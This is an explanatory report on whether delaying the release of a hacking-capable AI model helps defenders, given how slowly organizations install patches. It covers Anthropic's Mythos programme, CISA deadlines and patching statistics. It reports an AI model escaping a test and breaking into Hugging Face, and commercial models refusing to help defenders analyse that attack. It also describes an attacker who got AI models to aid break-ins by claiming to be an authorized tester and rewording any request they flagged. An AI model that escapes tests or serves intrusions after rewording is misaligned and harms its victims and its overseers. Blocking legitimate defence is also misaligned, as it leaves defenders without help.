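# Patching speed and the value of delaying an AI model's release

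## How vulnerabilities get fixed, and where a release delay fits in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to gain access to a system or cause harm. In 2026, AI models became so good at finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them that the developer Anthropic withheld a finished model from the public. A release delay is the time during which a developer keeps a finished model from general use. The usual justification is that defenders, the people who write and run software, can make repairs before attackers get the same tool. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) described Anthropic's reasoning this way in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, writing that the software industry as a whole needed time to prepare.

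The protection a release delay provides depends on how far repairs get before the delay ends. Each repair has five stages, mostly handled by different people: discovery, a private report, writing the patch, publication, and installation. A system stays open to attack until the patch is installed.

### From discovery to installation

Discovery can take decades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the restricted model, describes a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for unusually careful security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it remotely. In FFmpeg, which much other software uses to encode and decode video, the model found a 16-year-old flaw. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without flagging it.

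The finder then reports the flaw privately to the maintainers (the company or volunteers responsible for the software), because announcing it at once would show attackers where to strike before a fix was available. Finders often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the maintainers have fixed the flaw. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw privately and described it publicly only once a patch existed. For many flaws that were still unpatched in April, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short string calculated from the text. The string doesn't reveal the text, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can check that it matches.

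Next the maintainers reproduce the fault, find its cause, change the code and test that the change breaks nothing else. The result is a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. Large software companies employ people for this work, but many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, depend on a few volunteers. When a model finds flaws quickly, the reports go to those few people. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organizations alongside its announcement, partly so that maintainers could respond.

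Publication makes the patch available to everyone, usually with a short description and a CVE ID, the vulnerability's number in the public register Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Attackers can now learn what was wrong.

A patch protects a system only once it is installed. The OpenBSD maintainers have fixed their 27-year-old flaw, but attackers can still crash a firewall whose owner has not installed the update. Remediation means removing a vulnerability from a system in use, normally by installing the patch. Some machines cannot be patched. *BOD 22-01*, a directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to federal agencies, tells them to take such a machine off the network or isolate it so that little can reach it. CISA adds that such a machine is most likely old and unsupported and has to run almost without interruption, which makes disconnecting it unattractive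 too.

Anthropic uses "zero-day" for any flaw that the software's developers did not previously know about. In counts of attacks, the term covers only vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a patch exists, so it excludes a flaw that a researcher reports and the developers patch before attackers exploit it. An N-day is a vulnerability that is still open on some systems after its patch or description becomes public, where N is the number of days since publication. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given system, so the same flaw may stay open for two days at one company and two years at another.

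### The KEV catalog and its deadlines

Large organizations don't install every patch immediately, and CISA does not ask federal agencies to. CISA's 2021 directive reported that attackers had publicly exploited fewer than 4% of all vulnerabilities with a CVE ID. Of those, 42% were being used on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. CISA concluded that agencies should stop spreading their effort over thousands of flaws that may never be attacked, and it set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

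CISA adds a vulnerability to the list if it has a CVE ID, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it in real systems, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. CISA says it adds an entry within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation. If it doubts the evidence, it leaves the vulnerability off and keeps an internal note. The list therefore omits flaws that attackers are using but that have no clear remedy yet. An entry shows only that somebody exploited the flaw at some time, perhaps years ago.

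Listing a vulnerability sets a deadline for federal civilian agencies to fix it. The 2021 directive gave them two weeks by default, or six months if the CVE ID dated from before 2021. In practice, most deadlines were between 14 and 21 days, according to 陳 (2026), *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, on the Taiwanese technology site iThome.

CISA replaced those rules on 10 June 2026. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) an agency asks four questions about each vulnerability:

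- Can outsiders reach the affected machine over the internet?
- Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would success give the attacker partial or total control?

Depending on the answers, the agency has 3, 14 or 60 days, or may wait until the next upgrade. According to 陳, the three-day limit includes weekends and applies to a KEV entry on a publicly exposed machine if an attacker can either automate the attack or take total control. CISA says it made the change because attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

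Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timetable. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called it "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and pointed out that the directive does not address vulnerabilities without a patch. CISA has already set deadlines about this short. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one on Tuesday 27 October, for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. These deadlines do not bind hospitals, banks or town councils, though any of them may use the catalog as a guide. How much the deadlines speed up patching even at the agencies has to be measured.

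### The release delays of 2026

Developers had delayed model releases before. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over about nine months because it worried about machine-written disinformation and spam. The 2026 delays are instead due to concerns about hacking, and began with Anthropic's announcement on 7 April.

On that day Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Anthropic said the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and had already found thousands of severe ones. Instead of releasing it, Anthropic gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. These organizations could scan their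 own code and open-source code, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use. By June, several hundred infrastructure organizations had access, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

Anthropic's terms for ending the restriction concerned safeguards. The company said it had no plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class to everyone. It first needed better ways to detect and block their most dangerous outputs, which it planned to test on a weaker model. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the fixed vulnerabilities it could disclose. It did not specify what share of flaws maintainers would have to patch, or what share of systems owners would have to update, before a general release.

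That release came on 9 June 2026, 63 days after the announcement and 27 days before the 90 days for the report ran out. Claude Fable 5 was the first model of the Mythos class for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked that Anthropic had gone from regarding no existing safeguards as sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. However, the public did not get the model's hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes guardrails that pass questions on cybersecurity and biology to another model, Opus 4.8, instead of letting Fable 5 answer them. Organizations that already had access received the same model with some of the safeguards removed, under the name Mythos 5.

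The 63-day release delay is an imperfect measure of the defenders' head start. Many of the partners had longer, because they had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April. Attackers gained little on 9 June if the safeguards on Fable 5 worked. The delay that matters to attackers is the effective delay, which is the time until they can use equal capability from any source without working safeguards. A stolen password to a partner's account or a rival developer's less guarded model could end it early.

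Restricted access has since become a standing arrangement. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program and moved the Glasswing members into it. Security professionals apply to the program for one of three tiers of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer blocks.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed another delay. The company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", pushing back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen what users ask and what a model answers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage, in which Amodei says the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has no fixed length. It too will end only when the safeguards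 improve. This fits Amodei's view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them.

The six-week figure that Johnson's article attaches to the release belongs to a separate measure in the same essay. Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The two measures affect defenders differently. During a release delay, selected organizations can use the finished model to search their own code for vulnerabilities. A training delay also postpones the day when attackers might reach the next model, but in the meantime defenders have only the models they already use.

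The US government has arranged its own early access to AI models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A developer that takes part gives the government up to 30 days with such a model before passing it to other trusted partners, who are to use it to protect critical infrastructure. The companies that run power grids and payment systems therefore don't have the model during the government's 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The framework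 is voluntary, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider leaving room for the 30 days in their release plans.

Delays of this length help more with some flaws than with others, depending on which of the five stages of repair remain. Suppose a Glasswing partner finds an unknown vulnerability 20 days into a 63-day delay, and the maintainers publish a patch on day 50. The owners of affected systems then have 13 days to install it before the general release. If the maintainers need until day 70, the owners have no time to install the patch before the release. The patch for an N-day was public before the delay began, so only installation remains, and owners have the full 63 days to do it. A company that runs its own software on its own servers can sometimes complete all the stages in-house, without publishing anything.

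Nearly all other system owners have to wait for someone else to produce a patch and then install it, and a developer that withholds a model controls neither step. The value of the delay therefore depends on how many of the systems that were vulnerable when it began have been patched by the time the model is released.

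## Three views of what a delay buys

Nearly everyone who has written about the 2026 delays expects attackers to get equal hacking ability eventually. They disagree about how much defenders can do before then, and whether installing patches matters most. Some think a delay of a few weeks or months is worthwhile because large vendors can repair software that billions of people use. Others think it helps little because many organizations patch slowly and other developers soon match the withheld model. Still others judge a delay by something other than patching, such as the safeguards a developer builds in the meantime. Several writers, as well as Anthropic, hold more than one of these views.

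### A head start for the largest vendors

A few companies and open-source projects make the operating systems, browsers and network equipment that nearly everyone else runs, so one repair at the source can protect many machines. Anthropic's case for Project Glasswing depends on this. In a May update, Anthropic argued that fixing flaws in its partners' code lowers the risk for every organization that relies on that code, and so for "billions of end users". Its best example is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

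Anthropic chose its partners for this kind of reach. When it added about 150 organizations in June, it estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

Amodei estimated the head start at six to 12 months. Speaking to financial firms on 5 May, he said that Chinese models were that far behind Anthropic's and that organizations had roughly that long to fix the vulnerabilities Mythos was finding, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. Counted from that day, the period would end between November 2026 and May 2027. It is an estimate of the effective delay, because it ends when a rival catches up, whatever Anthropic releases. By this reasoning, the general release of Fable 5 in June did defenders little harm, provided its safeguards held.

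Amodei's argument also depends on the supply of flaws running out. He told the same audience that "there's only so many bugs to find", and that developers could use models like Mythos to write more secure code from the start. If he is right, every repair permanently reduces the number of flaws attackers can exploit, and a hard year of patching could leave defenders better off than before. But repairing the flaws could still take more than a year, especially if each stronger model finds some that the last one missed. Amodei acknowledged that Mythos had already identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities and that developers had fixed only a small fraction.

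The supply of vulnerabilities showed no sign of running out by the autumn. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) described an exponential rise in vulnerabilities that would take a long time to level off. He was writing after "Black October", a run of critical disclosures that included the PHP2Shell flaws and others in the coding platform GitLab. The rise doesn't refute Amodei, because defenders working quickly through a finite stock of flaws would produce the same pattern. Lambert thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working".

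*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "preparation time" to mean the period in which defenders with the best closed models can act before the same ability may become available without the same safeguards. The likely source is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. AISI, a government body that tests AI models, measured a gap of four to seven months and concluded that defenders had "a short window to prepare".

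AISI did not argue that developers should withhold models. Defenders have time to prepare whenever open-weight models trail closed ones, even if the closed models are on general sale with working safeguards. They can also prepare in ways other than patching. AISI repeated official British advice to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defences, and Anthropic recommended hardened default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs because they help without "any single patch landing in time". An organization that spends four months on such measures gains from the delay even if it patches no faster.

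Some of Anthropic's critics accept the head start but object to who gets it. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie called early access for the largest vendors "sensible" because it lets them patch before adversaries catch up. But they worried about industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software. Language models do best on code that resembles their training data, so Mythos probably finds fewer flaws in these specialized systems when a general engineer runs it. An attacker who knows the field could supply the missing expertise. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted Anthropic to give structured access to academic researchers and specialists in such fields.

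The software developer Andrew O'Shei raised a similar objection to OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-6 Cyber to vetted defenders. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026), he welcomed the head start but pointed out that companies with expensive security contracts depend on open-source projects that can't afford them.

Anthropic has moved some way towards these critics. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying the patches. In August, with *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it launched a $35 million fund for open-source security. If Anthropic's estimate is right, the head start had reached well under 1% of those who needed it when the company released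 Fable 5.

### Slow patching and fast followers

Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thinks attackers will get dangerous models whatever developers do. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), he called keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He argued that open-weight models were already good enough to speed up an expert's attacks and that users could easily remove their guardrails.

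Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS Research reconstructed the campaign from files he had left on a hacked server. His prompts were often vague, and the models worked out the details themselves as they looked for exposed services, wrote exploit code and collected data. He told them he was doing authorized security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren believes the same man could now do as much with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own computer.

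The case is good evidence that ordinary break-ins don't require a withheld model. It is weaker evidence about finding unknown flaws and turning them into working attacks, the skill that set Mythos Preview apart. Uren conceded that the open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was worse at this than the leading closed models. Delaying a release can still protect people for as long as that difference lasts.

Uren was writing mainly against mandatory guardrails and export bans, and his argument does not rely on patching times. He wanted governments to focus on tightening security across public and private systems, which he called "a heavy lift". That work would take time, so someone could accept everything he says about open-weight models and still want a few months' delay.

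*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes the argument from slow patching most clearly. IAPS calls installing patches the "last mile". After a patch comes out, the owners of thousands or even millions of machines still have to find out which ones need it. Hospitals and public utilities have particular trouble because they often can't take systems offline. Some old equipment no longer has a vendor that writes patches, so researchers may find flaws in it that nobody ever fixes.

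When a model finds flaws faster, the same overworked people have more patches to install. IAPS warned that this could leave millions more systems vulnerable. It cited Log4j, a widely used software component in which a flaw put millions of systems at risk overnight in 2021. IAPS expects that finding flaws this serious two or three times as often would overwhelm the people who patch. A programme like Glasswing could therefore make organizations that are slow to patch less safe for a while, even as it improves the software.

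IAPS still wanted more staged access, including a separate Glasswing for operational technology, the equipment that controls power grids, water treatment and factories. The partners known in April were mostly information technology firms and did not include makers of industrial equipment such as Siemens and Rockwell. Anthropic's June expansion brought in power, water and healthcare organizations, which addressed part of IAPS's criticism. IAPS also wanted public money for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software.

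Slow patching also weakens the case for a short delay more than the case for a long one. IAPS cites a survey in which most infrastructure sectors installed patches quarterly or less often. An operator that patches once a quarter may have no maintenance round during a 63-day delay, but it will have at least one in six months. If Amodei's window is real, some of the slow organizations can install patches during it.

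Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, combined the two objections. It argued that restrictions may become "increasingly ineffective" as open-weight models catch up, and that the bottleneck is now checking and installing fixes. It also said that restrictions can hinder defenders. In July, OpenAI's own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial frontier models to help analyse the attack, but safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. The episode shows that defenders outside a vetted group can lose time to measures aimed at attackers, but it isn't a direct argument against delaying a release, because the safeguards were on models already in general use.

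Aspen Digital wanted the US government to get models to critical infrastructure operators, along with people trained to check the results. Otherwise, it warned, the operators would receive "noise without signal".

### Judging a delay by something other than patching

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with its partners so that they could fix software, but it kept the model from everyone else mainly because it lacked the necessary safeguards. Anthropic alone judged when those safeguards were ready. On 2 June it said it had "yet to develop" them, and it released Fable 5 seven days later.

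A delay of this kind succeeds if attackers can't get harmful help from the model once it is out, regardless of how many hospitals have installed their updates. Amodei has since applied the same reasoning to progress in general, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November has the same purpose. Johnson described it as a delay to a model's release, and reported that it gives researchers time to develop new protections and that Amodei may extend it if progress by January disappoints him.

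Safeguards protect people only from the model that has them. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* objected in the spring that the strategy works only if every developer of an equally capable model adopts safeguards, including Chinese developers of open-source models. Once one developer releases such a model without safeguards, targets can rely only on their own security. Good safeguards can therefore prolong the effective delay, but someone still has to use that time to fix or shield systems.

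Another group would use the delay to make whole kinds of attack stop working. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, wrote that when attacks become cheap, the long-term answer usually comes from changes in the technology around the attackers that make the old method cost too much or fail too often, rather than from trying to "patch a little harder".

The CHERI Alliance's *AI has compressed the attack timeline* promotes one such change, processors that enforce memory safety. These stop a program from reading or writing memory outside the area assigned to it, which blocks many attacks even if the faulty code has not been fixed. The alliance exists to promote this technology, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it still called Anthropic's caution with Mythos "responsible". An existing machine gets this protection only when its owner replaces the processor, and very few owners will do that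 during a two-month delay.

Owners can shield old machines in months rather than years, because they can install a firewall without touching the machine itself. Schneier and another co-author, Barath Raghavan, proposed in Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that defenders separate the systems they can patch from those they can't. Phones, browsers and major internet services are easy to patch. A factory controller or a thermostat often isn't, so it belongs behind a restrictive firewall that someone keeps up to date. Schneier and Raghavan still thought there could be "a few years of constant hacks" before defenders gain the upper hand.

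Average patching times can also mislead because attackers exploit so few vulnerabilities. Just Security put the historical share of vulnerabilities exploited at 5 to 6%, and IAPS put it at about 1% of the more than 48,000 added to the public register in 2025. CISA built its KEV catalog on the same observation, though to set patching priorities rather than to judge release delays. If attackers keep to a small set, an organization that fixes those flaws promptly and neglects the rest may be fairly safe even though its average patching time is very long. But past shares reflect how much skilled labour an attack used to take. Just Security considered Mythos distinctive because it could exploit flaws without human help, and attackers with such a model could exploit many more of them.

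### Where the views part

Seven factual questions separate these positions:

1. How long do organizations take to install patches? Anthropic's case needs many of them to be quick, at least with the most widely used software.
2. How many more systems does each extra day of delay protect? Slow patching makes a delay worthless only if this number is close to zero.
3. Do the fixes exist before the model comes out? In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that "almost none" of the reported flaws had a patch.
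4. What does a published patch give to attackers? Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, warned from inside Anthropic that it "provides a roadmap to the bug".
5. Which systems update themselves, and which does nobody ever patch? A delay of any length does little for a machine that will never get the update.
6. How long does it take others to match the withheld model? Amodei's window depends on the answer, while Schneier on Security disputes that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities in the first place.
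7. Can anyone get organizations to patch faster? Just Security made the success of Glasswing depend on it.

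## How long organizations take to patch

CISA's KEV catalog gives researchers a common set of exploited vulnerabilities to measure, but published medians for how long organizations take to fix them include nine days, 43 days and 174 days. A two-month release delay would seem ample if the median were nine days, but might seem nearly useless if it were 174. All three figures come from large numbers of real systems. They differ because the researchers counted different things, treated unfixed flaws differently and looked at different machines.

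### Four years of scanning data

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) uses the largest dataset, with 1.01 billion records from more than 10,000 organizations. Each record is a vulnerability instance, meaning one vulnerability on one machine, and all the vulnerabilities are in the KEV catalog. Qualys sells vulnerability scanning and patching software, and it prepared part of the analysis for the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a widely read annual study by the US telecoms company Verizon.

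Qualys sorted the records into four yearly cycles, each running from November to October, and drew a survival curve for each. Each curve shows the share of instances still open a given number of days after CISA added the vulnerability to the catalog. The latest cycle, which ended in October 2025, had 527 million instances.

| Days after KEV listing | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
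| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Instances in the cycle | 68.7 million | 120.8 million | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |

In the latest cycle, 68.1% of instances were still open a week after listing and 35.0% after 28 days. The share then fell more slowly, to 20.6% at 91 days, 13.4% at 182 days, and 9.0% at 364 days, or about 47 million instances.

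Organizations patched fastest in the 2023–24 cycle, at every point on the curve. A year later they had slowed to near the 2022–23 level. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a workload that grew 78% in a year and concludes that companies need "machine-speed pipelines" for patching. Abbasi heads threat research at Qualys, which sells such automation, but the measurements don't depend on that conclusion.

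The 2021–22 column is a poor baseline because CISA launched the catalog in November 2021 and organizations were new to it. Qualys advises caution with that cycle. The choice of baseline affects one of the company's headline findings, that the share of critical KEV vulnerabilities still open after a week rose from 56% in 2022 to 63% in 2025. For the catalog as a whole, the share still open after a week was highest in the 2022–23 cycle.

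That headline comes from a separate curve that Qualys calculated for critical vulnerabilities in calendar year 2025. On that curve, 85.2% of instances were open on the day of listing, 63.0% after a week, 33.1% after 21 days and 11.9% after 90 days. Owners evidently dealt with critical flaws faster than with the rest of the catalog, where 20.6% of instances were open after 91 days. The two curves cover different vulnerabilities and slightly different periods, so a reader shouldn't combine their figures into one timeline.

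The last point on each curve also needs care. A vulnerability listed in October 2025 could not have been observed for 364 days by the time the analysis came out in May 2026. Qualys acknowledges this and thinks it may make the end of the curve look slightly better than it was. It may also make the end look flatter. In the latest cycle, the share open at day 364 is almost identical to the share open when observation stopped (8.9%). In the 2021–22 cycle, observation continued well past a year, and the share fell from 18.0% at day 364 to 11.1% by the end. Some owners patch after more than a year, and the newest data can't yet include those patches.

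### One machine or the whole organization

Qualys also calculated that, for the instances they did close, owners took a median of nine days after a scanner first detected the flaw. The median was the same in each of the last two cycles.

Verizon reports that the median time to what it calls full resolution was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. It found that organizations fully remediated 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38%. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* adds that these figures cover more than 13,000 organizations, and that the median number of KEV vulnerabilities an organization had to patch rose from 11 to 16. Verizon's summary doesn't define "full", but it probably means that an organization has dealt with every affected machine.

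An example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a company has ten machines with the same vulnerability, and a scanner detects all ten on the same day. Staff patch seven of them on days 2, 3, 5, 9, 14, 20 and 30. The other three are a server that can go offline only at the end of the quarter, a laptop in a drawer and a computer that runs a laboratory instrument. Staff patch those on days 60, 90 and 200.

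On day 45, the security manager reviews the seven closed tickets, which took a median of nine days to close. Three machines still have open tickets, and the company will not reach full remediation until day 200. Both the nine-day median and the 200-day total correctly describe the same patching effort. If nobody ever patches the laboratory computer, the company will never reach full remediation, however quickly its staff dealt with the other nine machines.

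The gap tends to widen with the number of machines, since one unpatched machine prevents full remediation. Suppose an organization has a 91% chance of patching each affected machine within a year, independently of the others. With 14 such machines, it would patch them all about 27% of the time (0.91^14 ≈ 0.27). In reality, unpatched machines probably cluster in the same organizations, which makes full remediation more common than this calculation implies. Still, it shows how only 9% of instances can remain open after a year while organizations fully remediate only 26% of vulnerabilities.

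Follina, a 2022 flaw that let attackers take over a Windows computer with a specially made Word document, followed the same pattern. The average affected organization in the Qualys data had about 400 vulnerable machines. After a week, 79% of them were still unpatched, and after 23 days, 42% were. About 65 machines remained unpatched after three months and 15 after a year. An organization matching these averages would have patched 96% of its vulnerable machines after a year but still not have fully remediated Follina.

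Organizations fully remediated only 26% of the KEV vulnerabilities they faced, so Verizon's median of 43 days can't cover all of them. It presumably covers only the ones they finished, which would mean they had fully patched only about 13% of their KEV vulnerabilities within 43 days of detection. The 74% they didn't finish would include flaws like Follina, which remained unpatched on a few machines, as well as flaws that nobody had started to patch.

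The increase from 32 days may also be smaller than it looks. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), the 32 days referred to perimeter devices, such as firewalls, which sit between an organization's network and the internet. GreyNoise (2025), a threat-intelligence company, gave a median of 38 days for the whole catalog in its account of the same report. If that is the right comparison, the median rose by five days instead of 11. The decline in full remediation from 38% to 26% isn't affected, since both percentages cover the whole catalog.

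The 174-day figure comes from *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a study for the security company Bitsight. Its data are from 2023, so it is older than the other two figures. Edwards used Bitsight's external internet scans of 1.4 million organizations to record when each was first and last seen with a given vulnerability. An organization therefore counts as vulnerable until it has fixed the last affected machine visible to Bitsight. The median time to fix was 174 days for KEV vulnerabilities and 621 days for others.

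All three medians start from detection, but they have little else in common:

| | Qualys | Verizon | Edwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for KEV vulnerabilities | 9 days | 43 days | 174 days |
| What the owner has to fix | One machine | Probably every affected machine in the organization | Every affected machine visible from the internet |
| Vulnerabilities not yet fixed | Left out | Probably left out | Included |
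| Period | November 2024 to October 2025 | 2025 | 2023 |

The nine days are a reasonable estimate of how soon a typical machine gets a patch, if it gets one. An organization can stay vulnerable for longer, because one unpatched machine, such as the laptop in the drawer, may be enough to let an attacker into the network.

### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

A median that leaves out unfixed flaws makes patching look faster than it is, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be missing. Similarly, if medical researchers measured survival after a diagnosis only among patients who had already died, the disease would seem to kill faster than it does. They developed survival analysis to include patients who are still alive, and it works equally well for vulnerabilities that are still open.

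Edwards used a standard method called the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It recalculates the share of cases still open every time somebody fixes one:

S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all times tᵢ up to t at which a fix occurs

Here S(t) is the share of cases still open at time t, nᵢ is the number open and under observation just before time tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number that owners fix at that time.

In the ten-machine company, staff have patched four machines by day 9, so the share open is 60%. Suppose somebody steals the laptop, still unpatched, on day 10. The scanner can no longer detect it, so the analyst will never know when staff would have patched it. Counting it as patched would overstate the company's patching speed, and counting it as open forever would understate it. The estimator instead includes the laptop up to day 10 and then drops it. Five open machines remain under observation,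 so when staff patch one on day 14, the share open falls to 60% × (1 − 1/5), or 48%. This assumes that staff would have patched the laptop at the same rate as the other machines, which is doubtful for equipment that people have lost track of.

The Qualys curves also count instances that are still open, so they show how much the closed-only medians understate patching time. In the latest cycle, the median time from KEV listing to closure was 13 days for instances that owners eventually closed. For all instances, the median was between 7 and 28 days, or about 18 days if owners worked at a steady pace between those two points. The difference is modest because owners had closed 91% of the instances by the end. It would be much larger for Verizon's measure, where most vulnerabilities were never fully remediated.

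Averages can be even more misleading. The average time from detection to closure fell from 32.0 days to 23.6 in the latest cycle, although the share of instances still open was higher at every point on the curve. Qualys attributes the fall to organizations moving faster on the flaws they fixed. They may have, but the average probably also fell because the slowest closures in the latest cycle haven't happened yet. An instance that takes 500 days to close can already be part of the average for 2021–22, which was 79.5 days, but not of the average for 2024–25. The latest average will rise as owners close more of the old instances.

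Qualys also left out records that its customers had marked as ignored, disabled or deleted. This is sensible for false alarms, but it may also exclude real flaws that customers marked as ignored because they had decided not to fix them.

### When the clock starts

The Qualys analysis measured patching time in the same data from two starting points, a flaw's KEV listing and its detection by a scanner. In the latest cycle, the share of instances still open a week after listing rose from 60.0% to 68.1%, while the share still open a week after detection rose only from 58.3% to 60.2%. Owners were therefore nearly as quick in the first week after detection as they had been a year earlier.

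CISA's listing date is the same for everyone, but a scanner may find the flaw on a particular machine much later, for instance when somebody reconnects an old laptop. If that happens two months after listing and the owner patches the laptop the next day, the patch took about two months measured from listing but only one day measured from detection. Measuring from detection reflects the owner's quick repair but leaves out the two months during which an attacker who reached the laptop could have used the flaw. Detection only means that the flaw has appeared in the scan results, which the person responsible for the machine may not read for some time.

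A flaw in WinRAR, a program for compressing files, shows how much the starting date can matter. Organizations took an average of 137 days after public disclosure to fix it, and attackers had been using it for 110 days before the disclosure. Qualys gives the "average window of exposure", the time from first exploitation to repair, as 247 days. The longer figure is better for estimating the harm that attackers could do, but it overstates how long organizations take to patch, because nobody could have installed a patch during the first 110 days.

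Bitsight sometimes starts measuring patching times years late. It could not detect one Microsoft Exchange flaw from 2020 until September 2023. By then, the organizations that patch promptly had presumably fixed it, leaving mostly slow or neglectful ones to observe. Edwards calls the remaining cases forgotten vulnerabilities that owners may never fix. They raise the median patching time, even though the measurements omit the years before Bitsight started looking.

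For a patch that comes out during a release delay, it would be most useful to measure from the date the patch is published, but none of the three medians does this. The KEV listing date often comes later, sometimes by years, because CISA waits for evidence of an attack. In the latest cycle, owners had already closed 63.7 million instances (12.1% of the total) before CISA listed the vulnerabilities, and the Qualys curves count these as closed on day 0. For most of the other instances, the time from listing to repair understates the patch gap, because the patch was probably already available by the listing date.

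### Whose machines the data cover

The Qualys data covers only machines that paying customers have the company scan for vulnerabilities, so it leaves out small businesses without a scanner and servers that customers forgot to include. Qualys's customers include most of the 100 largest US companies. Edwards found that organizations with more employees generally fixed KEV vulnerabilities faster, so the data probably makes patching look faster than it is across the economy.

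Bitsight can observe more organizations because it doesn't need their permission, but it sees only their internet-facing systems, and only flaws it can detect without attacking them. Edwards could therefore study only 195 KEV vulnerabilities, about a fifth of the catalog at the time. The data include almost no vulnerabilities in programs that people run on their own computers, such as web browsers.

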